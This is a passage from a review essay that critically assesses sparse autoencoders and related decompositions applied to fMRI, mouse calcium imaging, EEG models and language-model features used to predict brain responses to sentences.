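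| NMF | 19.2 | 3.0 | 61.5 | 10.4 |
| ICA | 11.8 | 2.9 | 207.0 | 34.9 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 104.6 | 17.8 | 218.9 | 50.5 |
| Autoencoder and ICA together | 104.5 | 17.9 | 250.1 | 58.0 |

Even the best single method matched only about one concept in six. A language model had suggested every concept based on the photographs that most activated a pattern, so most of its suggestions were not confirmed in a typical participant.

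On measured responses alone, the autoencoder clearly did best. It found at least twice as many concepts as single voxels did in every participant, while the older decompositions did worse than single voxels on average. But the comparison may have been unfair to the older methods, because the researchers used enough ICA and NMF components to explain 90%, 95% or 98% of the variance. In noisy data much of the variance is noise, so this rule probably kept many components that were mostly noise. Norman-Haignere, Kanwisher and McDermott had chosen six components because using more made predictions of new data worse, and Khosla and colleagues had chosen about 20 with a criterion that penalises unnecessary components. Using NMF on measured responses from the same dataset, Khosla and colleagues found clear components for faces and food, although they decomposed the whole ventral pathway at once.

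With predicted responses, the autoencoder's lead over ICA almost disappeared at the 0.5 threshold. The lead averaged 12 concepts, with a standard error of about 11 across participants, so it could easily be due to chance. ICA found more concepts in three of the eight participants, and those three had completed every trial. At the 0.8 threshold, the autoencoder did better in seven of the eight.

These figures pool the patterns of four autoencoders with different settings and of several ICA runs. Wasserman and colleagues report single runs in the appendix, with results that match those for participant 1. There, one ICA run explained 18.1% of the concepts and one autoencoder 15.7%. ICA explained more in 12 of 13 groups of regions, including the PPA (12.8% and 6.8%) and the colour-sensitive and shape-sensitive area hV4 (11.4% and 4.8%), though the two were nearly equal in the EBA. The exception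 was the visual word form area, where the autoencoder explained 7.6% and ICA only 0.2%. Since single voxels explained 3.0% there, the ICA run may have failed.

The main text says that the autoencoder provides the largest number of interpretable concepts with and without predicted responses. That is true of the pooled averages, but not of single runs with predicted responses.

ICA and sparse autoencoders may perform similarly because their goals overlap. A sparse signal is usually near zero and occasionally large, which makes it far from Gaussian, so ICA, which looks for non-Gaussian signals, will often find sparse ones. Ingrid Daubechies and colleagues claimed that two ICA algorithms widely used for fMRI select for sparsity rather than independence. *Independent Component Analysis for Brain fMRI Does Indeed Select for Maximal Independence* (Calhoun, Potluru and colleagues, 2013) rejected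 this claim and argued that their experiments did not prove it.

However, the two methods do not find exactly the same concepts. Pooling their results raised the share of explained concepts by 2.1 percentage points, or about 28 concepts, over the better method alone. Pooling repeated runs of the same method added 0.7 points for the autoencoder and 0.2 for ICA.

### Sparsity and width

Wasserman and colleagues varied the autoencoder's expansion factor and the strength of its sparsity penalty separately, which makes it possible to ask whether an overcomplete dictionary is useful. The values are percentages of concepts that scored above 0.5:

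| Sparsity penalty | Expansion factor 0.5 | Expansion factor 1 | Expansion factor 2 | Expansion factor 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.1 | 14.4 | 16.8 | 18.2 |
| Strength 1 | 19.2 | 18.6 | 19.8 | 21.1 |
| Strength 2 | 18.2 | 19.2 | 20.9 | 23.3 |
| Strength 4 | 22.0 | 22.5 | 22.5 | 25.0 |

The penalty made more difference than the width. An autoencoder with half as many latents as voxels and the strongest penalty explained 22.0% of the concepts, more than one with four times as many latents as voxels and no penalty (18.2%). Widening the dictionary eightfold under the strongest penalty added 3.0 points, whereas adding that penalty to the narrowest dictionary added 9.9. At the 0.8 threshold with the strongest penalty, widening the dictionary raised the share only from 3.6% to 3.8%, or about three concepts.

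Even the gain of 3.0 points may be partly an artefact. These percentages come from the half of the photographs that the researchers used to choose the best pattern for each concept, so they include lucky matches. The widest autoencoder with the strongest penalty scored 25.0% on this half but only 15.7% on the other. Lucky matches become more common as the number of latents grows, and the widest dictionary has eight times as many latents as the narrowest. The appendix does not give held-out scores for the narrower dictionaries, so we can't tell whether they are actually worse.

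The results are therefore only weak evidence that fMRI responses need an overcomplete dictionary. The ICA result also weakens the case for one, since ICA never has more components than voxels but, in participant 1, explained more concepts than the widest autoencoder.

This result does not show that the brain has fewer features than a region has voxels. The expansion factor is the ratio of latents to voxels, but a region provides far fewer independent measurements than voxels. If 1,000 voxels contain only 200 independent measurements, a dictionary of 500 latents has an expansion factor of 0.5 but is still overcomplete for the data. The score also counts only concepts that a language model can name, so a wider dictionary could contain additional features that don't count because no caption describes them.

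### The contribution of predicted responses

Predicted responses enter the analysis twice. The decompositions learn from them, and the scoring uses them to find the photographs that activate each pattern most. For participant 1, the appendix makes it possible to separate the two effects. The table gives the percentage of concepts above 0.5, with several runs pooled for ICA and for the autoencoder:

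| Method | Trained and scored on measured responses | Trained on both, scored on measured | Trained and scored on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single voxels | 2.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 |
| ICA | 0.8 | 10.0 | 18.3 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 6.2 | 8.2 | 17.4 |

Single voxels need no training, so their first two values should be equal. They differ by 0.9 points, which suggests that small differences between these columns mean little. ICA's improvement from 0.8% to 10.0% is far larger. Training on predicted responses made ICA's patterns much easier to interpret, even in measured brain activity, while the autoencoder gained only about two points. ICA was again ahead when the researchers scored single runs on measured responses, with 10.4% compared with 5.6%.

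Scoring with predicted responses then roughly doubled the scores of all three methods, including single voxels, which had not changed. One explanation is that the predictions contain no measurement noise. With measured responses, the ten photographs that activate a pattern most will include some that ranked high because of noise, and these lower the score. The other is that the predictions contain structure from the image model behind the encoder, which makes patterns look more consistent than they are in the brain.

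The encoder builds on DINOv2, an image model trained on a large collection of pictures. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Generalization in Visual Brain Decoding via Encoder-Generated fMRI*, tested the same encoder on NSD by withholding a category of photographs, such as those with animals. They then used the encoder's predicted responses to that category to help train a decoder, a model that reconstructs photographs from fMRI. A decoder trained without any data for the category lost most of its ability to reconstruct objects in it.

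An encoder trained without anyone's responses to the category still predicted them well enough to recover 41% of this loss, though real responses were more useful. When Kim and colleagues gave a simpler encoder an untrained image network instead of a trained one, its predictions hardly helped. They conclude that the ability to handle new categories comes largely from the image network.

Predicted responses can therefore contain a category for which that person's brain responses were never measured. Wasserman and colleagues say that their decompositions use no image features or labels, so every representation they find must come from brain activity. This is true when they use measured responses alone. But predicted responses are computed from DINOv2's features, and only the mapping from those features to voxels is learned from brain data. If DINOv2 distinguishes surfing from skiing more sharply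 than the participant's visual cortex does, the predicted responses may do so too.

The risk is smaller than in Kim and colleagues' experiment because BrainExplore's encoder was trained on responses to ordinary photographs of all kinds. Wasserman and colleagues also checked their explanations on measured responses. But the final score is an average, so a pattern that scored 0.9 on predicted responses and 0.2 on measured ones would pass the 0.5 threshold. The middle column of the table is a better guide to what the brain data support. In that column, ICA still has about 130 concepts and the autoencoder about 110 for participant 1.

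A direct test would be to decompose the image model's own features and check whether the same concepts appear in similar numbers. Researchers have used such features to predict brain responses, but BrainExplore does not include this comparison.

### More patterns and more matches

The autoencoder has far more patterns than ICA, so it has more chances to match a concept. Suppose a concept appears in 5% of photographs and has the maximum factor of 2, so that a pattern needs three matches among ten measured photographs. Ten random photographs would contain at least three matches about 1.2% of the time. With an expansion factor of 4, the autoencoder for a region of 2,000 voxels has 8,000 latents, so about 90 of them would pass by chance.

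Splitting the photographs into halves largely solves this problem. The researchers choose the best pattern in one half and require it to pass again in the other, where a meaningless pattern would again have only a 1.2% chance of passing. But having many patterns still gives some advantage. A random mixture of voxels may respond somewhat more to beaches than to other scenes, and among thousands of random mixtures, a few may do so strongly. These would also respond strongly to beaches in new photographs, even if the brain doesn't represent beaches that way.

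Single voxels are a partial control for this. Wasserman and colleagues counted every voxel twice, once for high and once for low responses, so this baseline had at least as many candidates as an ICA run. It explained only 6.7% of the concepts in participant 1, compared with 18.1% for ICA, so having many candidates is not enough by itself. The paper reports no comparison with an equal number of random patterns, which would serve the same purpose as the random-network controls for language-model autoencoders.

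Counting patterns instead of concepts makes the autoencoders look much better than ICA. The four pooled autoencoders had 15,748 patterns with a score above 0.5, compared with 305 for the pooled ICA runs. The autoencoder count is the basis for the paper's claim to have found thousands of interpretable patterns. But the autoencoders explained about as many concepts as ICA, so they had around 70 patterns per concept, while ICA had between one and two. On measured responses alone, the autoencoders had even more interpretable patterns (30,005) but fewer than half as many concepts, or around 300 patterns per concept.

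Wasserman and colleagues removed near-duplicates by discarding any pattern whose voxel weights correlated above 0.5 with those of a higher-scoring pattern. This would not remove patterns that respond to the same photographs but cover different parts of a region. They observed that the autoencoder's patterns are more compact than ICA's and form clusters on the cortex, although neither method is given the voxels' locations. They consider this biologically plausible, but the autoencoder may instead have divided a widespread response into many local pieces, much as a large dictionary trained on a language model splits one feature into several.

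The concept counts also contain duplicates. The concepts listed for one photograph of a surfer include "surfboard", "surfer", "surfing", "waves" and "water activities". A single pattern that responds to surfing photographs could pass the threshold for all of them. The 219 concepts that the autoencoder explains in an average participant therefore probably correspond to far fewer separate features, and the same applies to the other methods' counts.

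### Agreement across people and regions

The patterns mostly fit what neuroscientists already know about the regions. In the EBA, Wasserman and colleagues found patterns for surfing, soccer, tennis, frisbee, jumping, tooth brushing, hands and neckwear. The soccer, frisbee and jumping patterns came from ICA. In the PPA, they found patterns for landscapes, commercial buildings, stone buildings and kitchens, a finer division than the usual one between indoor and outdoor scenes. The PPA's known role does not obviously explain its patterns for collages, screens and healthy food.

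As a broader check, the researchers asked a language model which concepts fit each region's known function. Most of these had an interpretable pattern in the expected region. However, the check does not penalize concepts that appear in unexpected regions, so a method that found every concept in every region would get a perfect score.

A comparison between participants addresses this weakness. For each region, Wasserman and colleagues measured overlap by dividing the number of concepts found in every member of a group by the number found in at least one member. They compared this with the overlap when each person's concepts came from a randomly chosen region. For pairs of participants, the average overlap ranged from 0.67 to 0.84 but was significantly above the random comparison (p < 0.05) only in the EBA and the occipital place area (OPA), another scene area. For all eight participants, the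 overlap ranged from 0.35 to 0.61 and was significant in six of nine regions: the EBA, the OPA, the PPA, the fusiform body area, the fusiform face area and the occipital word form area. It was never significant in the occipital face area, the retrosplenial cortex or the visual word form area.

In the fusiform face area, the concepts found in two people had an overlap of 0.73, but this was not significantly higher than the overlap between random pairs of regions. This means that different regions share many of the same concepts. Many areas may really represent these concepts, but the overlap could also come from how the areas are labelled. A photograph of a surfer also contains a body, water and an outdoor scene, so areas that respond to any of these could all receive the label "surfing".

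### Testing a component with new pictures

The food component shows how hard it is to determine what a pattern represents from natural photographs, even after much more testing than any BrainExplore pattern has had. Khosla and colleagues first analysed four participants, registered their hypotheses publicly, and then found the same component in the other four. It also appeared in a separate fMRI dataset. To check that the component did not just reflect the many pictures of food in NSD, they selected equal numbers of photographs from nine categories, including airplanes, clocks and giraffes. NMF again produced components for faces and food, but no component was as selective for any of the other seven categories.

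Khosla and colleagues also compared food with similar-looking objects, and trained a model to predict the component's response to any picture. Among 1.2 million new pictures, the 1,000 with the highest predicted responses all contained food. This use of predicted responses is safer than BrainExplore's because the team had already found the component in measured data and used the predictions only to test it. *Selectivity for food in human ventral visual cortex*, by Jain, Wang and colleagues (2023), independently reported responses to food in the same dataset.

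Fang, Khosla and Kanwisher (2024), in *Reassessing the Food Selective Component in Human Visual Cortex*, scanned six new people. They estimated the component's weights in each person from their responses to 50 NSD photographs, then showed them new pictures. The component again responded more to food than to other things in natural photographs, and responded similarly when the photographs were grey. The difference was smaller in pictures of tabletops and similar scenes within arm's reach. They found no higher response to food when food and other objects were cut out and placed on a white background. They suggest that the selectivity may depend on the food's surroundings.

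*Graspable foods and tools elicit similar responses in visual cortex* proposes another explanation, that these areas respond to food as an object that people grasp and use. The study notes that the analyses of NSD reported no selectivity for tools, even though the photographs include scissors and utensils. If either explanation is right, the component is real but "food" is not quite the right label for it.

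Later studies have given the music component more support. Boebinger, Norman-Haignere and colleagues (2021), in *Music-selective neural populations arise without musical training*, found a very similar component in ten people with almost no musical training. Norman-Haignere, Feather and colleagues (2022), in *A neural population selective for song in human auditory cortex*, also found separate responses to music and speech in recordings from electrodes inside the skull. These recordings do not depend on blood oxygen or on mixing within voxels.

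Wasserman and colleagues acknowledge that their automatic labels can be wrong and that only targeted experiments could confirm the new representations. For the tooth-brushing pattern in the EBA, such an experiment would have to separate the effect of the toothbrush from that of the raised hand and open mouth, for example by using images of people holding a spoon or a microphone in the same position.

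## Decomposing AI models trained on brain recordings

BrainExplore used a trained model to generate extra responses, then decomposed them. Freeman and colleagues instead decomposed a trained model's internal activity, which let them pool recordings from many mice. Linking the resulting latents to the brain requires further evidence.

### A sparse autoencoder inside POYO+

POYO+ is a decoder, a model that uses an animal's neural activity to predict what the animal saw or did. It was trained on the Allen Brain Observatory, a public collection of calcium imaging recordings from the mouse visual cortex. The model first compresses a recording into a smaller set of vectors. Its last attention layer combines these vectors with a query for one task, such as identifying the direction of a moving grating, and returns 64 numbers for each time step. A linear layer turns these numbers into a prediction.

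Freeman and colleagues trained a TopK autoencoder on the 64 numbers, with 192 latents (an expansion factor of 3) and 20 active at a time. They inserted it before the linear layer, so that every prediction had to pass through the latents. Each dictionary pattern is therefore a direction in POYO+'s 64-dimensional output space, not a pattern across neurons. Because the earlier layers are nonlinear, the pattern does not directly show which neurons contributed to it.

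Suppose the model really had 192 features with 20 active at once. The spark condition would require at least 40 dimensions, and the compressed-sensing bound with a constant of 1 would require 20 × ln(192/20), or about 45. The 64 dimensions would meet both requirements, but they would fall short of the compressed-sensing bound if the constant were above 1.4.

The autoencoder reconstructed the 64 numbers with an R² of 0.885, and the predictions became somewhat worse:

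| Prediction | POYO+ alone | With the autoencoder | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of the grating | about 45% correct | just above 40% | 12.5% |
| Temporal frequency of the grating | about 45% correct | just above 40% | 20% |
| Running speed | R² about 0.57 | R² about 0.52 | |

The loss of five percentage points is about 15% of POYO+'s improvement over chance for direction and 20% for temporal frequency, though Freeman and colleagues call it modest. The autoencoder evidently failed to reconstruct some of the information that the decoder relied on.

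### What the tuning maps measure

To interpret the latents, Freeman and colleagues used the responses of the primary visual cortex to gratings that moved in eight directions (which they call orientations) at five temporal frequencies, giving 40 combinations. They mapped how strongly each latent was active for each combination and counted the combinations above a threshold. The median latent was above the threshold for 40% of the combinations, compared with 90% for the original 64 dimensions.

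In other words, a typical latent responded to about 16 of the 40 combinations instead of 36. A latent that responded to a single direction at every frequency would cover only 5, and one that responded to a single frequency in every direction would cover 8. Some latents were much more selective than the median, including a group of 14 that responded to gratings moving at 270 degrees. But the median doesn't support the paper's description of the latents as monosemantic.

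A more basic problem is that the maps show a latent's activity against the directions and frequencies that POYO+ predicted, not those the mouse saw. Suppose a grating moves at 90 degrees and POYO+ wrongly gives 270 degrees a probability of 0.7. A latent that is strongly active on this trial will appear to prefer 270 degrees. POYO+ is wrong on more than half of all trials. The researchers averaged activity over trials where the model gave some direction or frequency a probability above 0.5. It is presumably right more often on these trials, but they don't report how often. They could have avoided the problem by using the true labels, which the experiment provides.

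Even with the true labels, latents for direction would be unsurprising at this point in the network. The linear layer has to compute the direction from the 64 numbers, so training must arrange them to make this easy. A model trained on the same recordings only to model pupil position might have no direction latents in its last layer, although the brain activity would be the same. The direction latents therefore confirm that the autoencoder can find features known to be necessary for the model's task, but they add little to what neuroscientists know about the visual cortex.

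### Cell types and ablations

The cell-type result is more interesting because nobody trained POYO+ to predict cell types. In the Allen recordings, each genetic line of mice carries the calcium indicator in a particular class of neurons. Freeman and colleagues concentrated on VIP and SST neurons, two kinds of inhibitory cell, because these were the easiest to identify. On recording sessions it had not been trained on, a simple classifier could tell the lines apart almost as well from the latents as from the original 64 numbers.

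However, the genetic label applies to a whole recording, so a classifier could use any difference between recordings of the two lines, such as the number of visible cells or the brightness of the indicator, and not just how the cells respond to stimuli.

The researchers looked for a closer match with biology in the direction tuning of VIP and SST neurons. Earlier work had found that many directions inhibit VIP neurons, while SST neurons are less selective for direction. Consistent with this, latents associated with VIP had more and larger negative weights in a regression that predicted direction. The result held in eight separately trained autoencoders, but all eight decomposed the same POYO+ model, so this shows only that the result doesn't depend on the autoencoder's starting point. A negative weight in a regression on latents is also quite different from a drop in a neuron's firing.

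Ablation gives more direct evidence about the model. Freeman and colleagues set chosen latents to zero and had POYO+ predict from the rest. When they ablated the latents for gratings at 0 degrees, accuracy fell sharply for that direction and hardly changed for the others. The pattern was similar across 12 autoencoders. POYO+ therefore uses these latents to identify gratings at 0 degrees.

They also ablated the latents associated with SST neurons. The accuracy of identifying SST recordings fell from 0.73 to 0.56 (p < 0.05), while the accuracy for VIP did not change significantly. This experiment shows where a separate classifier finds information about cell type, but it can't show that POYO+ uses that information, because POYO+ has no output for cell type. The researchers had selected these latents because they helped a regression identify SST, so some loss of accuracy was to be expected.

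The unchanged result for VIP is a useful control, since general damage would probably have affected both cell types. The paper does not report ablating an equal number of randomly chosen latents. Freeman and colleagues attribute the remaining accuracy for SST to latents that carry information about both cell types, and accept that the autoencoder did not completely separate the two.

### What a decoder uses and what a brain uses

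POYO+ predicts a mouse's running speed from recordings of its visual cortex, which does not control the legs. Ablating the latents behind this prediction would make it less accurate but would not explain how the mouse runs. The recordings contain information about running, and the decoder uses it, but the visual cortex may use that information for something else, such as adjusting its responses to a moving scene, or may not use it at all.

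The brain may also depend on a feature that POYO+ doesn't use, either because the feature doesn't help with any of the training tasks or because the microscope didn't record the neurons that carry it. As Freeman and colleagues point out, an ablation inside a decoder resembles a brain lesion, but it shows what the decoder uses, not what the mouse uses. Finding out what the mouse uses requires an intervention in the living brain.

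Even an artificial network can contain information that it does not use. *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) measured how often this happens in three models trained on electroencephalography (EEG), which records the summed electrical activity of many neurons through electrodes on the scalp. The study took 63 descriptors that specialists already use, such as the power of a brain rhythm or the synchrony between two electrodes. It tested each one in all three models on five clinical tasks, including sleep staging and detecting depression, which gave 945 combinations.

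A descriptor counted as encoded if a linear regression could predict it from the model's activity. The researchers then removed the directions in the activity that were correlated with the descriptor and checked whether the model became worse at its task. They found 847 encoded cases (89.6%). Removing the descriptor significantly impaired the model in 648 of them and had no clear effect in the other 199, almost a quarter.

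The 648 cases may overstate how many descriptors the models use separately, because many EEG descriptors are correlated and removing one also removes part of the others. The method is also limited to properties that researchers have already named. A simple classifier that used only the confirmed descriptors recovered, on average, 79% of the models' advantage over a classifier given random numbers, but only about 56% for detecting stress. A sparse autoencoder could help find what these descriptors miss, because it doesn't need a list of candidates.

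### Sparse autoencoders on EEG models

EEG foundation models are large networks that learn from unlabelled recordings, often by filling in hidden sections. They are a better target for decomposition than POYO+ in one respect, because no list of training labels determines which features they should contain. Decomposing a model is also better justified than decomposing raw EEG. *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) trained autoencoders directly on EEG, but acknowledged that there is evidence for superposition in artificial networks and no equivalent evidence for EEG data.

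The amount of data can also approach that of language models. *Learning transferable human physiology from two million hours of sleep with SleepFM-2* (Thapa, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on 235,865 overnight recordings. The model divides its input into one-second pieces, so two million hours give 7.2 billion time steps, close to the 8 billion tokens that Bricken and colleagues used. Neighbouring seconds of sleep are very similar, so the effective amount of data is smaller. SleepFM-2 also receives signals from the heart, muscles and breathing, so a latent could reflect a change in breathing and have little to do with the brain.

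*Mechanistic Interpretability of EEG Foundation Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lehn-Schiøler, Kjær and colleagues, 2026) applied TopK autoencoders to the original SleepFM and two other EEG models, REVE and LaBraM. The work was motivated by the concern that doctors have little reason to trust a model whose predictions they cannot explain.

A common way to label a latent is to remove something from the input and see whether the latent's activity changes. Cao, Li and Zhu (2026), in *From Perturbation Sensitivity to Sparse Autoencoder Feature Interpretation*, show that this can be misleading. They compared removing the alpha rhythm (8 to 12 cycles per second) from EEG recordings with removing an equally wide band at 30 to 34 cycles per second. They used REVE, another EEG model called CBraMod, and DINOv3, an image model that received the EEG as a picture. They tested each model on three datasets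 and at three depths, with a separate TopK autoencoder for each of the 27 configurations.

For every latent *j*, they measured the share of samples $p_j$ on which it was active, and then computed

$$R=\frac{\operatorname{mean}_j\,\big|p_j^{\text{alpha removed}}-p_j^{\text{original}}\big|}{\operatorname{mean}_j\,\big|p_j^{\text{control removed}}-p_j^{\text{original}}\big|} .$$

The average *R* was 7.33, and *R* was above 1 in all 27 configurations. These high values may not mean that the latents respond specifically to alpha, because removing alpha also changed the signal itself between 3.4 and 8.3 times as much as removing the control band. The signal changed more because EEG contains much more power at low frequencies.

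To make the comparison fair, Cao and colleagues blended the filtered signal with the original until both edits changed each trial by the same amount. In the dataset with the largest imbalance, this typically meant removing only 12% of the alpha rhythm's amplitude. The average *R* fell to 1.42, and 19 of the 27 configurations were still above 1. The average was 1.81 for REVE, 1.41 for CBraMod and 1.02 for the image model. Training on EEG may therefore have made the two EEG models somewhat more sensitive to alpha, though the models also differed in other ways.

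Even this conclusion depends on how one measures the size of an edit. When Cao and colleagues instead divided the original effects by the spectral energy removed, the average ratio was 0.28, and alpha had less effect than the control band in all 27 configurations. The latents that responded most selectively to the removal of alpha were also poor detectors of it in unedited recordings. Their correlation with alpha power averaged −0.07. The absolute value of the correlation averaged 0.14, compared with 0.10 for other equally active latents.

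The test data came from only 2, 4 and 15 people in the three datasets, so the exact ratios are uncertain, but the problem is general. For example, a random-ablation control for POYO+ would have to match both the number of latents removed and how much removing them changes the model's activity.

There seem to be no published sparse autoencoders yet for foundation models of fMRI or intracranial recordings, and POYO+ remains the main example for recordings of single neurons. *GeoSAE* (2026) decomposes a model of brain MRI scans, which show anatomy rather than activity.

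### Auditing brain-computer interfaces

A brain-computer interface translates brain activity into an action, such as moving a cursor or producing speech. Differences between the decoder and the brain matter less here, because the user depends on the decoder and engineers need to know what it relies on.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Reveals Shared Causal Subspaces in Brain-to-Speech Decoders* (Maghsoudi, Mishra and Dutta, 2026) reports an audit of this kind that didn't use a sparse autoencoder. Electrodes inside one person's brain recorded activity while the person spoke, mimed and imagined the same 100 Mandarin sentences. For example, the researchers took a decoder trained on mimed speech and replaced the activity of some of its artificial units with those units' activity for the spoken version of the same sentence. If the decoded speech improved, those units carried useful information from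 spoken to mimed speech.

No single unit made much difference, and the average effect on the correlation between decoded and real speech was about 0.0001. Small groups of units improved the decoding of mimed and imagined speech, but adding more units made it worse. In the decoder's later stage, the most useful units for two different sources overlapped five to eight times as much as expected by chance, while in the early stage the overlap was no greater than chance. These results come from one participant and one type of decoder. The researchers also appear to have ranked the units and tested the groups on the same recordings, which would exaggerate the improvement.

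Spoken sentences were the most helpful source. Maghsoudi and colleagues suggest this may be because the participant could hear their own voice, which adds information about the sound. A decoder that relies on the brain's response to the user's voice would be of little help to someone who cannot speak. Replacing whole units can't settle whether hearing is the reason, because each unit may carry information about both hearing and articulation. A sparse autoencoder might separate the two, and engineers could then ablate only the latents for hearing.

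Freeman and colleagues also propose using ablation to remove sensitive information, such as genetic identity, from a decoder, but their results show that this is not yet reliable. After they ablated the SST latents, a classifier could still identify SST recordings with an accuracy of 0.56, and a more powerful classifier might do better. Removing latents also requires keeping the autoencoder in the decoder, which makes the decoder less accurate. Engineers who use the autoencoder only for inspection can keep the original decoder and its accuracy, but they cannot inspect the 11.5% of the variance that the autoencoder does not reconstruct, and the decoder may rely on information in it.

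## Predicting brain responses from the sparse features of AI models

Wasserman and colleagues learned their dictionaries from fMRI responses, which are noisy and scarce. Researchers who instead learn a dictionary from an artificial network's activity have practically unlimited, noise-free data. They need brain recordings only to fit the regression that predicts brain responses from the latents, though the small size of the recordings still limits this regression.

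### From latents to voxels

If $f_i(s)$ is the activation of latent *i* for a sentence or picture *s*, the encoding model predicts the response of voxel *v* as

$$\hat{y}_v(s) = c_v + \sum_i w_{v,i}\,f_i(s) .$$

A positive weight $w_{v,i}$ means that the predicted response rises with the activation of latent *i*, so researchers treat a voxel's weights as a description of what it responds to. They assess accuracy by correlating predicted and measured responses to stimuli left out of the fit. Many then divide this correlation by the noise ceiling, the highest correlation that measurement noise allows.

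An experiment may have 200 sentences and more than 30,000 latents, so infinitely many sets of weights fit the data perfectly. Researchers narrow them down by penalising large weights. Ridge regression penalises the sum of the squared weights, while lasso uses an L1 penalty, which sets most weights to zero. If two latents have identical activations for every sentence, ridge gives them equal weights, while lasso may keep either one and drop the other. The weights therefore depend partly on the penalty, even when the predictions are good.

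### Ambiguous weights in dense models

Most encoding models use the network's original, dense activity. Zeng and Gallant (2025), in *Disentangling Superpositions*, argue that superposition in these features makes the encoding model's weights hard to interpret. Different combinations of concepts can then produce identical predictions, so the weights do not determine which concepts a voxel responds to.

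Suppose word vectors have two dimensions, with time at (1, 0), space at (0, 1) and number at (0.6, 0.8), the same geometry as the tone, light and air puff. A regression gives a voxel the weights (3, 4). These weights are 5 times the number direction, which suggests that the voxel responds to number. They are also 3 times the time direction plus 4 times the space direction, which suggests that it responds to time and space. Both descriptions are of the same model, which predicts a response of 3 to time, 4 to space and 5 to number, so no recording can be evidence for one description over the other.

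In a sparse model, each of the three concepts has its own weight. A voxel that responds to number has the weights (0, 0, 5), and one that responds to time and space has (3, 4, 0). For a word that is only about number, the first set of weights predicts a response of 5 and the second predicts 0, so a recording can distinguish them. This works only because the sparse code is a nonlinear function of the dense vector. A linear encoder would compute three activations from the dense vector's two values, so one activation would be redundant and the ambiguity would return.

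Zeng and Gallant's Sparse Concept Encoding Model converts word vectors into a larger number of sparse, non-negative "concept atoms". It predicted the fMRI responses of people listening to stories as well as dense models did, and its weights separated the overlapping cortical maps of time, space and number. *Discovering Semantic Subdimensions through Disentangled Conceptual Representations* (2025) describes a related method that divides each word vector into several shorter vectors, each for one kind of meaning, and maps these to voxels.

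Unlike a dense model, a sparse model can represent a voxel that responds to number but not to time or space. If many voxels were like this, the sparse model should predict better. The two models are equally accurate, so either such voxels are uncommon or the noise in fMRI hides the difference. How well the sparse model separates these concepts also depends on the stories. If the stories mention numbers mostly in dates, the atoms for number and time will be active together, and the regression cannot reliably divide the response between them.

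### Responses to 200 sentences

*Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (Lepori, Kay and Tuckute, 2026) used latents that reflect a word's context as well as the word itself. Eight people listened to 200 varied sentences, three times each, in a 7-tesla scanner, which gives a clearer signal than the usual 3-tesla one. The researchers ran the same sentences through Gemma-2-2b, a small open language model, and took the 2,304 numbers that describe its activity after a middle layer. They converted these numbers into latents with two existing autoencoders, a JumpReLU one with about 16,000 latents and a Matryoshka one with 32,768. They then averaged each latent over the tokens of each sentence.

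The researchers also added surprisal as a predictor. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability that a language model gives to each token, averaged over the sentence, and it measures how hard the sentence is to process. Without it, a latent could predict a voxel's response just because the latent tends to be active in difficult sentences. For each voxel, they used lasso to select latents and then fitted a ridge regression on the selected latents and surprisal.

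An earlier analysis of the same recordings found two main components, one for processing difficulty and one for how abstract or concrete a sentence is. Lepori and colleagues first tested their method on voxels that followed one of these components. The Matryoshka latents predicted about as well as the dense activity, using an average of 18 latents per voxel, and the JumpReLU latents did slightly worse. Both latents and dense activity predicted significantly better than surprisal alone for voxels that preferred abstract or concrete sentences (p < 0.001), but neither did for voxels that responded to difficult sentences.

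The selected latents mostly agreed with the earlier interpretation. Of 160 voxels that preferred abstract sentences, 156 had a negative weight on a latent for scenery, and 144 had a positive weight on a latent for emotions and relationships. A latent for people involved in events lowered the predicted response of the "abstract" voxels but did not reliably predict the response of the "concrete" ones, an asymmetry that a single component could not show.

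The researchers tested whether the selection was stable by repeating it on two separate halves of the sentences. Of the 15 latents selected most often in each half, 11 were the same. For single voxels, the overlap (the number of latents selected in both halves divided by the number selected in either) averaged only 0.24 for "abstract" voxels and 0.19 for "concrete" ones. If each half selected 18 latents for a voxel, an overlap of 0.24 would mean that about seven were the same. The method is therefore more reliable for describing groups of voxels than single voxels.

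Lepori and colleagues also used the same regression procedure to compare their method with three other sets of interpretable features: Zeng and Gallant's dictionary of 1,000 concept atoms, 985 older word features, and language models' answers to 29 yes-or-no questions about each sentence. Their method predicted responses in the language areas better than several of these alternatives. Zeng and Gallant's atoms describe words without their context, which is a disadvantage when the stimuli are whole sentences.

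### Voxels tuned to people

Some voxels responded reliably to the sentences but followed neither of the two main components. The latents predicted most of these voxels poorly, with an average score of about 0.1 after correction for noise. To find exceptions, the researchers took the latents selected for one voxel, fixed the signs of their weights, and tested how well they predicted every other voxel. Among 160 voxels, a group of 32 shared the same predictors. The shared latents responded to people's actions, relationships, emotions and pronouns.

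The researchers then fixed a profile of ten latents, with an expected sign for each latent's weight, and searched another 1,490 voxels. The latents predicted 275 of these voxels well. A voxel matched the profile if at least seven of its ten weights had the expected sign. In the five of eight participants who had more than three matching voxels, 143 of 178 matching voxels (80%) lay in a part of the left temporoparietal junction that previous studies had linked to reasoning about other people's thoughts. Only 20 of the 86 voxels (23%) that the latents predicted well but that did not match the profile lay there.

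This concentration is good evidence that the voxels form a real group, because the researchers did not use location to select them. It is weaker evidence about what the group does, because Lepori and colleagues did not separately locate the social reasoning areas in these participants. They also do not know whether the other three participants lack the profile or whether the data were too noisy to find it. Sentences about relationships usually mention people, emotions and pronouns together, so new sentences would have to vary these separately to show what the voxels respond to, just as testing the food component required pictures of food without its usual surroundings.

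### Frontal and temporal language areas

Lepori and colleagues next examined five areas of the language network, three in the frontal lobe and two in the temporal lobe. Surprisal alone predicted the frontal areas relatively well. Neither the latents nor the dense activity significantly improved the predictions in one frontal area, the middle frontal gyrus. Both clearly improved the predictions in the temporal areas (p < 0.001).

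The researchers repeated the comparison on two other datasets. In one, five people read 1,000 sentences, and in the other, people listened to nine stories. In both, adding features to surprisal again improved predictions least in the middle frontal gyrus and most in the anterior temporal area, so the difference between areas is not specific to the 200 sentences. The middle frontal gyrus may still represent more than difficulty, since the latents may miss a property that matters there.

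Apart from this difference in degree, the areas shared many predictors. Latents selected for one voxel predicted another voxel in the same area with an average score of 0.51, and a voxel in a different area with 0.50. The score dropped more between people, from 0.61 within a participant to 0.49 across participants. Across all language voxels, the regressions selected 828 different latents at least once, but only a few were selected often in every participant.

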